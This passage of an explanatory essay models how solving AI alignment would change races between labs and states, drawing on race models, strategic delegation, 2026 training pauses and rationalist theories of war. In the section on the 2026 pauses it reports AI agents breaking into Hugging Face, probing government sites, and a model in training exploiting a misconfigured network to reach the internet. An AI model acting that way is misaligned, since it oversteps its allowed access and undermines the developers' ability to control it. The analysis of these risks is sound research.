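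Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Low collective alignment limited how well the principals could do even when conditions were otherwise good. The pattern also held in runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures set at values from 0 to 1, though the theoretical limits became less precise in larger games.

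These results support the view that better control usually helps, though it doesn't guarantee good outcomes. They don't show how much of the loss in a real rivalry would remain under perfect control, because the researchers drew the payoffs at random instead of estimating them from any market or arms race. The researchers also left out randomised strategies, because no available method could find all the relevant equilibria in large games.

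In another experiment, the researchers tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play in 100 random games of each size. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and the play of agents with fixed skill may never reveal those other outcomes. Watching agents act alone also doesn't show how well they would do together. A laboratory could therefore test its own system thoroughly and learn little about how it would fare against a rival's.

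### How far the proof reaches

Lemma 2 refutes the claim that perfect control guarantees good outcomes with a single counterexample, which is enough. It would apply equally to two human lawyers who served their clients perfectly, so it doesn't identify a danger specific to AI. It also doesn't show that such games are common. In the car example, perfect control can give the best result. If each car shared its passenger's preferences, the first would never do worse by taking the beach road, and the second would never do worse by taking the motorway. Those choices give the passengers a total payoff of 10, the maximum.

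How bad a typical equilibrium is depends on which games count as typical. Quattropani and Scarsini studied games with random payoffs in which every player has two choices. As the number of players grows, the average payoff in any equilibrium without randomised choices, if one exists, approaches a predictable value, provided that no two payoffs are tied. For payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an equilibrium average of about 0.67 and a best achievable average of about 0.82. The regret is then about 15% of the range from worst to ideal welfare, compared with 98% in Matrix 3. But real rivals' payoffs are not independent of each other. A lead in weapons is valuable to one state for the same reason that it threatens another, so this milder result is no better a forecast than Matrix 3.

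The model also leaves out much of what principals can do. Each has exactly one agent and cannot act after delegating, and all the agents choose once, at the same time. A real government could call its rival, withdraw an order or respond to a betrayal later, any of which might allow cooperation. It could also use the extra time to prepare an attack. Sourbut and colleagues suggest future work on games in which principals also act or aren't matched one to one with agents.

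Sourbut and colleagues prove that any three of their four measures can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value, so individual skill does not logically imply collective skill. The two might still go together in practice. But to show that agents capable enough to serve their principals perfectly would also be capable enough to cooperate, one would need evidence that such agents find bargains their principals can trust.

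Finally, low welfare need not mean catastrophe. Multiplying or dividing every payoff in Matrix 3 by a million leaves the 98% unchanged, so the matrix could describe two shops that overspend on advertising or two states that destroy each other. To show that competition could cause a catastrophe, one must also show that the lowest payoffs include something like nuclear war and that rivals have reasons to choose it. High welfare doesn't rule out catastrophe either, because it counts only principals' payoffs. States or firms could reach their best joint outcome while people who command no AI lose all influence over their future.

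### When a principal wants a different agent

The proof assumes that principals want agents that share their goals. Economists who study strategic delegation have found that a competitor can gain by appointing an agent with goals that differ from its own, because rivals respond to the agent they face.

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analysed two firms whose owners care only about profit. The owners first choose how to reward their managers, who then learn each other's contracts and compete. When the managers compete by deciding how much to produce, each owner does best to reward sales as well as profit. A manager rewarded this way produces more, and the rival manager cuts production because they expect the extra supply to lower the price.

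Suppose that the price is 60 minus the two firms' total output, and that each unit costs 30 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 10 units and each firm earns 100. If A's owner instead gives four fifths of the weight to profit and one fifth to sales revenue, A's manager produces 14 units and B's produces 8. A then earns 112 and B earns 64. If both owners do this, each manager produces 12 units and each firm earns 72. These figures follow from Fershtman and Judd's formulas and don't subtract the managers' pay.

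Matrix 4: the owners' profits

| | B rewards profit only | B also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| A rewards profit only | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| A also rewards sales | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

The choice of agent is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which rewarding sales plays the same role as deploying. Customers benefit from the lower price, so an outcome that harms competitors does not necessarily harm everyone else.

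The result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. A firm that raises its price can expect its rival to follow, so each owner rewards its manager for being less aggressive, and both firms earn more than if their managers maximised profit. Sklivas found the same contrast in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). Strategic delegation therefore makes competition fiercer only where acting aggressively makes the other side back down.

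Sourbut and colleagues set aside how principals respond to one another's choice of agents. For states with obedient AI, the economic models suggest that a government might want a system that cared more about winning a dispute than the government did, in the hope that its rivals would give way. Such a system would score below 1 on individual alignment by its principal's choice. But rivals would have less reason to give way if the government could overrule the system in a crisis. The government would have to give up some control to gain the advantage, so a competitor may not want perfect control.

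The advantage also depends on what rivals know. Fershtman and Judd argue that every owner wants its manager's incentives to be common knowledge, since a secret contract cannot influence a competitor. In the basic version of perfect control, rivals can't check an AI's orders, which weakens any threat made through those orders. Letting rivals verify the orders would make both peaceful and aggressive commitments more credible.

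*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites behavioural experiments suggesting that delegating decisions to a constrained autonomous agent can act as a commitment. It stops people from changing course during a game and limits their emotional reactions to what others do, which can help a group facing a shared risk. The paper also cites studies in which delegation made people more selfish, and even more willing to cheat.

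## How solving alignment changes the race to deploy

Most writing on AI competition concerns how much safety competitors will give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed an early model of this choice that later writers still build on. In the model, disaster comes from an AI that its makers fail to control, so perfect control would prevent this disaster.

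### Teams that trade safety for speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

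Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time. A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, these effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more. When *μ* = 1, two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) therefore choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the probability of disaster to zero.

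The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams that are bitter enemies, with *μ* = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

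With perfect control, the winner's AI works whatever precautions the team took. Every team in the model then drops its precautions without harming anyone, and the most capable team wins. The risk of disaster is zero regardless of how many teams compete or what they know. In the example with a 50% chance of disaster, each team's average payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Any remaining catastrophe must have another cause, such as what the winner does to the losers. An enmity of 1 means that a team would consider losing as bad as the disaster, but the model doesn't include anything that would make losing that bad.

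### A race that either side could decline

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot stay out of the race. Suppose instead that two states, A and B, can each choose to race to deploy a powerful AI or to restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 4 from the safer technology they already have. If either races, then with probability *p* an AI escapes control and causes a disaster, and both states get −100. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10. A state that races alone always wins. If both race, they are equally likely to win, so each gets 0 on average when there is no disaster.

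Matrix 5: a race with a shared disaster

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | −10 − 90*p*, 10 − 110*p* |
| A races | 10 − 110*p*, −10 − 90*p* | −100*p*, −100*p* |

The lone racer's expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. If B races, the disaster is equally likely whether or not A races too, so A's expected loss of 100*p* from the disaster is the same either way. Apart from that loss, A expects 0 from racing and −10(1 − *p*) from restraint. Racing is therefore A's best response to a racer at any *p* below 1, however bad the disaster.

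If B restrains itself, A can prevent the disaster by doing the same. A gets 4 from restraint and 10 − 110*p* from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above 6/110, or about 5.5%. The game is a stag hunt above that level and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

| Probability of disaster | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for each if both race | Game | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to justify restraint |
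|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −12 | −20 | Stag hunt | 33% |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | Stag hunt | 64% |
| 4% | 5.6 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |

Whether better alignment helps these states depends on whether they were already racing. If both were racing at a 10% risk, perfect control raises each state's payoff from −10 to 0. But if fear of a 20% risk had kept both out of the race, each was getting 4. Reducing the risk to 4% would then start a race that lowers each state's payoff to −4 and creates a chance of disaster they had been avoiding. Reducing the risk to zero removes the chance of disaster, but the states still race and each gets 0 instead of 4.

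The payoffs are invented, and other numbers can give a different game. If the payoff for winning were only 3, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium even at *p* = 0, because neither state would gain by racing alone. If the payoff for losing were 0, two racers would average 5 each at *p* = 0, more than they get from restraint. Perfect control creates a prisoner's dilemma only if winning is better than mutual restraint and losing is bad enough that, on average, both states do worse by racing each other than by mutual restraint.

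The assumption that a second racer adds no risk also matters. Suppose each racing state has an independent chance *p* of causing the disaster. Two racers then cause it with probability 2*p* − *p*², which is 19% if *p* is 10%. When *p* is exactly 10%, A gets −19 against a racing rival whether or not it races too. Above 10%, restraint is the best response whether or not the other state races, so neither state races. Between 5.5% and 10%, the game is still a stag hunt. At *p* = 0, the number of racers doesn't affect the risk, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

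### Why a larger disaster may not deter

The same cancellation is central to a model by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is aligned and creates value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of *D*. Their payoffs are:

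leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss (1 − *π*)*D* is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. A player prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But leading has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which depends on *D*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

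For example, suppose *V* = 5, *I* = 1, *D* = 50 and *π* = 90%, and the follower gains nothing. The leader expects −1.5 and the follower −5, so each player prefers to lead, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the other values stay fixed, the suicide region covers values of *V* from about 1.1 to 6.7. Raising *D* to 500 extends it to about 57. A worse disaster widens the range of *V* in which deployment leaves both players worse off, but it doesn't make either of them more willing to wait.

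Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Waiting does not protect a state from a rival's uncontrolled AI. But this argument assumes that the rival will deploy, so it covers only the right-hand column of Matrix 5. Tan also summarises a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players choose before the race starts, while his are already in it. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether both sides can still hold back.

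Perfect control sets *π* to 1, which removes *D* from every formula. When the follower gets nothing, both ends of the suicide region equal *I*, so the region vanishes. Competitors still want to lead because the leader takes the whole prize. The model therefore gives reason to expect them to rush under perfect control, but no reason to expect ruin.

Tan proposes requiring developers to post a large sum that they forfeit if they deploy unsafely. His formula multiplies this penalty by 1 − *π*, so it has no effect once alignment is certain. Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize, however, still works. If the follower gets 40%, the prize must be five times as valuable before players prefer to lead, and a share of one half removes the incentive to lead.

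A player may also believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan shows that this belief raises the benefit of leading by *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. If *D* was 50 and a laboratory with perfect control faced a rival with a 90% chance of alignment, that laboratory would gain an extra 5 from deploying first. Partial control, where only some actors have the solution, could therefore speed up the race. Once everyone has the solution, this motive disappears, although a government might still hurry if it believed that its rival would use obedient AI for terrible ends.

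### When better safety encourages deployment

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models rivals that can wait until they understand a technology better. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More capable versions are more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* again stands for enmity and is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

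Making the most capable version safer makes each use less dangerous, but it may also lead states that had held back to use it. In one example with *e* = 0.3, if the most capable version available to each state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both the leader and the laggard wait. Below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy those versions at every stage. An improvement from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall chance that the race ends in disaster. Once states are deploying their most capable versions, further safety improvements reduce the danger. States are more likely to be deploying them already if enmity is high, so safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals than between mild ones.

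The model also implies that a closer race isn't always more dangerous. A laggard with fairly effective technology and a strong fear of losing may gamble on deploying it immediately. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely and has less reason to gamble. A laggard that has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, tends to wait, and the risk rises when it catches up.

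At knowledge level 3, a state cannot cause a disaster, so neither result about the danger applies. Two states at this level both deploy, because a state that deploys alone is sure to win. Each then has an expected payoff of −*e*/2. If neither ever deployed, each would get −*q*, where *q* is the loss from an endless stalemate. When *q* is less than half of *e*, both states would prefer the stalemate, but neither can rely on it. For example, with *e* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, each expects −0.3 when both deploy, compared with −0.1 in the stalemate.

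However, Level 3 is safer than perfect control. Stafford and colleagues count three kinds of event as disasters: malfunctions, the spread of a weapon to other states or criminals, and changes in incentives that make states more willing to start or escalate a conflict. Perfect control prevents malfunctions, but obedient AI can still give states a reason to strike first. Solving alignment would then improve safety only partially, and partial improvements can backfire in this model.

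The draft offers autonomous weapons as a possible example. In 2022, major military powers were holding back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly for fear of killing civilians by mistake or escalating a crisis by accident. An AI that reliably followed orders would remove much of that fear, but the weapons would still affect the balance of power. Whether total danger would rise depends on how much of it came from malfunctions and how strongly fear of malfunctions restrained governments, neither of which the model estimates.

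### The dispute over which game the race is

Several commentators argue that nobody can stop the race because it is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable, since either side could break out of it and gain a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a state can build a bomb without using it, whereas building AGI amounts to using it. He thought deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was well above 50%.

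A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replies with a model much like Matrix 5. If nobody builds the AI, both sides get 0. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and doom is worth −*D*. Building alone is worse than joint restraint if the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, far below Ash's figure. Above that threshold, the race is a stag hunt, and an agreement depends more on each side trusting the other to hold back than on punishment.

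This threshold doesn't depend on the payoff for losing, so according to the post, fear of defeat can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but as in Matrix 2, a worse result for a side that restrains itself alone means it must be more confident that the other side will also show restraint. If the payoff for losing in Matrix 5 were −50 instead of −10, the confidence needed at a 10% chance of disaster would rise from 64% to 84%.

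The post's conclusion depends on misalignment. Its model gives a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is low, and perfect control would make that probability zero. The post supports its optimism about cooperation by citing AI company leaders who take loss of control seriously, including Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. Perfect control would remove that reason to cooperate. If the gain from winning were larger than the harm from losing, both sides might even prefer a race to a pause.

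Decision-makers act on their own estimate of the probability of disaster. A laboratory may have an obedient AI without being able to prove it, and leaders who doubted the solution would still be in a stag hunt. Wrongly believing that alignment is solved is more dangerous. If both governments in Matrix 5 made this mistake, they would race as if *p* were zero, and each would have an expected payoff of −10 if the true probability were 10%.

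Katja Grace writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people are plainly racing, but it doesn't follow that going fast is the best selfish strategy. For example, chess champions might play hard in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. In her main analogy, rival cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing another city do this is a poor reason to join in.

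With perfect control, a city that pulls in a horse knows that the soldiers inside are loyal to it. Its own horse is then safe, but a neighbour's horse is a threat, so the analogy no longer supports waiting. Grace's distinction is still useful. If a lead in obedient AI brought only a small or brief advantage, racing for it would be a mistake even with perfect control, so anyone who wants to justify racing would still have to show that the prize is large.

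### Competition between firms

Firms race for market share, and a firm that loses usually keeps some customers or can sell another product. In Tan's model, this means a larger share *S* for the follower, which weakens the incentive to go first. A state that fears conquest may expect no share at all. Perfect control is therefore less certain to create the prisoner's dilemma in Matrix 5 between firms than between such states, unless the winning firm can take the whole market or the loser goes bankrupt.

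Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the model of Armstrong and his co-authors to firms. Enmity here measures how bad a firm considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. If each firm pledges part of any enormous profits to good causes, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, and so does the effective enmity. Suppose two firms with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 know each other's capabilities and each pledges half its winnings. If they consider the loss of money to these causes 40% as bad as a disaster, the pledge reduces the chance of disaster in the model from 67% to about 49%. Perfect control would already prevent such a disaster, but the pledge would still make losing less bad and so reduce the pressure to hurry.

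Firms are also subject to governments, which can impose the kind of penalty that nobody can impose on rival states. In Matrix 5 at *p* = 0, a fine of more than 10 would be enough to deter racing. But regulators must choose to impose it, and Bova and his co-authors cite earlier work suggesting that existing competition law alone is unlikely to suffice.

Regulation can also create a shared loss. Bova and colleagues note that a disaster that people survived could still hit every firm equally if it led governments to ban the technology. Even if developers had perfect control of their AI, a customer might prompt the same ban by using an obedient AI to commit a crime. If a firm expected its rivals to take that risk anyway, the danger of a ban would again not affect its decision, because its own restraint would not prevent one.

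A more important difference is who bears the harm. In Matrix 5, the states' payoffs include the harm from the disaster. A firm bears the harm it does to the public only if courts or regulators make it pay, and it can lose at most what it is worth. Citing a whistleblower's claims about Facebook, Stafford and colleagues say that its owner, Meta, knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content to protect its market share. If so, the algorithms already served the company's aims while society bore most of the harm, so aligning them with the company would not have helped.

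If two firms both did better in a race than under mutual restraint, they would have no reason to negotiate a pause. The public would need other ways to influence them, such as laws, lawsuits or customers who leave.

### The pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, which seems to conflict with the view that competitors can't stop. But the reasons they gave show that much of this restraint depended on their imperfect control over their AI systems.

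Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that on 18 August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave as background its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The break-in was a failure of control, but Astra's hacking ability would be dangerous even in an obedient system if the wrong person gave the orders.

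OpenAI paused again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents behaving unexpectedly. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI later disclosed that a model in training had used a misconfigured network to get limited internet access on 20 September, and that the company had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI would have had no reason for this halt if it could control its models perfectly.

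Anthropic also announced temporary slowdowns after the summer's hacks by AI agents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI progress should slow enough for safety to keep up.

Amodei's second part, published on 30 November and covered by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage giving the main reasons as better alignment and better security for the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up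 a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued during the delay, while Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

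Sceptics doubt how much the company gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. In its October filing to sell shares, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, citing protection against theft of its weights, and it released new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches still believes something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

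The pauses do not show that the race is a stag hunt, because companies have more options than the racing and restraint in Matrix 5. A company can pause for six weeks, keep most of its position, and gain better security or a good reputation. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices because job candidates say those practices are why they chose Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Companies could still want to attract staff and customers if they had perfect control of their AI, but they would have to offer what those people cared about, and many might stop worrying once AI reliably did as it was told.

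Amodei himself thinks voluntary restraint is not enough, because only a law can ensure wide compliance. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, so it mainly guards against AI that escapes human direction. If every model were certain to obey, fewer legislators would have a reason to vote for the requirement. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, UA.News reports. Such a limit could still be useful even if every model obeyed, because it would also cap the power of whoever gave the orders.

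Fear of losing control was thus the main reason for OpenAI's September halt and part of the reason for its August pause and Anthropic's November delay. Developers with perfect control would probably drop most of this restraint. The definition used here also rules out theft, so Anthropic would no longer worry about its weights being stolen. If theft were still possible, perfect control would give Anthropic more reason to worry, because a stolen model would obey the thief as reliably as it had obeyed its owner.

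Companies might also still worry about misuse after alignment is solved, because a company with an obedient model may not know what a customer intends to do with it. That worry could justify delaying a public release, but it gives much less reason to delay training a model for the company's own use, or for a government that trusts itself to use the model well. A government that fears what a rival would do with obedient AI has a reason to hurry.

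## War between states whose AI obeys them

A government that fears a rival's obedient AI can also attack before the rival finishes building it. Wars have happened even though armies have mostly obeyed their governments, so perfect control over AI would not obviously prevent war. It would not obviously cause war either, because two governments that know how much a war would harm them have good reason to settle their dispute without one. Anyone who argues that obedient AI leads to war has to explain why they would fail to settle.

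### Why rational states should settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is that wars recur even though they are costly. Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 0.2. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7. If A had an 80% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.6 to 1, which is just as wide because the width is the sum of the two sides' costs. A strong state can therefore expect to profit from a war and still do better by accepting the concessions its strength would bring.

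Several familiar explanations of war don't address this puzzle. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they don't bargain. Fearon accepts that some leaders start wars out of bias, or because soldiers and citizens suffer the losses while the leaders enjoy the gains. Perfect control of AI would remove neither cause, since an obedient AI that advises against a foolish war still helps to fight it if its principal insists. Fearon asks whether sensible governments acting for their whole country could also end up at war, and he finds two convincing reasons they could: hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce. He finds a third reason, stakes that the two sides can't divide, weaker.

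### Hidden strength

States know things about their own forces that their rivals don't, and they have a reason to exaggerate their strength. For example, B may not know whether A has a secret AI weapon. Without the weapon, A has a 50% chance of winning and would accept a share of 0.3. With it, A has a 90% chance and would fight if offered less than 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it guarantees peace and keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 if A has no weapon, but if A has one, the offer starts a war worth −0.1 to B. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A has no weapon, the low offer is worth 0.54 on average, so B makes it and accepts a 20% chance of war.

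State A can't remove the danger by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say the same if it didn't. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russian leaders underestimated the Japanese military. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with an AI that could break into its rival's command network would have the same difficulty, since a demonstration would show the rival which vulnerability to fix. Perfect control of the AI doesn't solve this problem, because an obedient AI keeps its principal's secrets and bluffs when told to.

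Better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in most models of hidden information, states that learn the truth always settle, however much one of them has to concede. But Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war in 1939 once it became confident that it could not accept what would satisfy him.

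### Promises that a stronger rival would break

A commitment problem arises when a party cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later have reason to break. It can cause war even between states that know everything about each other. Suppose state B is about to deploy a powerful AI and state A is falling behind. B could promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing would then force B to keep the promise.

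Fearon's model shows when A would rather attack first. The two states dispute something worth 1 in every period from now on, and the winner of a war keeps all of it. A wins with probability *p* if it fights today and *q* if it fights after B deploys. War reduces A's payoff by the equivalent of *c* per period. A values a payoff one period away at *r* times the same payoff today, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − *r*) in total.

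If A attacks today, it expects *p* − *c* per period:

value of attacking = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *r*)

If A waits, the most that B can give it in the first period is everything, worth 1. After that, B can demand all that A would sooner concede than fight for, which leaves A with *q* − *c* per period:

value of the best peace = 1 + *r*(*q* − *c*)/(1 − *r*)

A attacks if the first value is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − *r* and rearranging gives the condition for a preventive attack:

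*p* − *rq* > (1 − *r*)(1 + *c*)

With *r* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12. If A's chance of winning would fall only to 45%, the left-hand side is 0.095 and A waits. If that chance would fall to 5%, the left-hand side is 0.455 and A attacks.

| A's chance of winning after B deploys | Value of attacking now | Value of the best peace | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | 3.25 | Waits |
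| 30% | 3 | 1.9 | Attacks |
| 5% | 3 | 1 | Attacks |

In the last row, A would expect to lose more from a later war than it could win, so B can take everything. A's share is then zero, the lowest it can be, so peace is worth at most the 1 that A gets in the first period.

A attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 42%. That is a fall of only eight percentage points, so the argument doesn't need an AI that makes B invincible. Fearon also stresses that A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects B to attack.

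Germany had a similar fear in 1914. Its leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which would threaten Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war alone.

In this model, both states know each other's strength and motives perfectly. The argument therefore still holds under verified control, where each state can check the other's AI and its current orders, because the problem is the orders B could give later.

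### What the condition depends on

The result depends on which state makes the demands. Fearon gives that role to the rising state, so it collects everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell gives that advantage to the declining state. If A made the demands in the last row of the table, and war also reduced B's payoff by 0.2 per period, A would keep 0.25 per period after B deployed. Peace would then be worth 3.25 to A instead of 1, and A would not attack. In Powell's version, if the states are patient and fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state attacks only when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 25 percentage points.

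The speed of the shift matters just as much. If the fall from 50% to 5% is spread evenly over 20 periods, the left-hand side of the condition never exceeds about 0.07, so A never attacks and accepts the same total decline peacefully. Powell finds that, in general, war becomes rational when power shifts faster than the states can compensate each other from what they save by avoiding war.

A state also has no motive to attack if the war would be costly enough. In the example, A's best peace is always worth at least 1, and an attack is worth less than that once *c* exceeds 0.4. A state that expected full nuclear retaliation would not attack even if it were about to lose everything, so the danger comes from attacks that a government believes it can keep limited.

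A concession can shift power toward the state that receives it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which refused partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A state that bought peace by handing over advanced chips or the weights of its best model would also have to worry that the other side would use them to demand more. Powell shows that war follows in such cases only if a single concession would make the other side suddenly stronger. If each concession makes little difference, the stronger side keeps taking a little more without a war.

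The race to build a superintelligence may look like a dispute over something indivisible, because only one state can be first. Fearon doubts that many disputes are over indivisible things, since states can trade other things or take turns. Powell argues that even if the prize is indivisible, two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser would have no reason to honour the result, which makes this a commitment problem too. The state that lost the draw over superintelligence would have to do nothing while the winner became strong enough to defeat it.

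Powell describes another cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. If each side has to keep arming to deter the other, peace can leave both worse off than war would. For example, if two equal states split resources worth 1 per period and an AI arms race took 0.3 from each, peace would leave each with 0.2, while a decisive war would be worth 0.3 to each. Both would do better still by disarming together, if they could trust each other to do so.

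### A rival's AI that works too well

Making B's AI more reliable can strengthen A's motive to attack. Suppose B's system puts A in the last row of the table if it works, and does no harm and leaves the two states evenly matched if it fails. When the system has a 20% chance of working, peace is worth about 3.16 to A and an attack is worth 3, so A waits. A attacks once the chance of working passes 26%, and perfect control raises that chance to 100%.

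However, failure might not be harmless. The AI Safety Newsletter notes that a state that builds superintelligence could threaten its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and that the system could threaten everyone if the state loses control. Rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. If a failure of B's system would reduce A's payoff by an additional 10, A would attack at a 20% chance of success too. Solving alignment removes A's fear of an accident in B's laboratory, but A still has reason to fear what B could do with a system it controls.

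### Striking first in a crisis

A state may also attack because it expects to do much better by striking first than by striking second. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

Suppose again that two equal states each face a cost of war of 0.2. If whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time, striking first is worth 0.45 of the territory, so both states would accept half. If AI that finds hidden missiles raises the chance of winning to 75%, striking first is worth 0.55. Each state then needs at least 0.55 of the territory, and no division can give both that much. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

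Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first is often enough by itself to start a war. Even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about this advantage, they did not think that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. He thinks the advantage mostly makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

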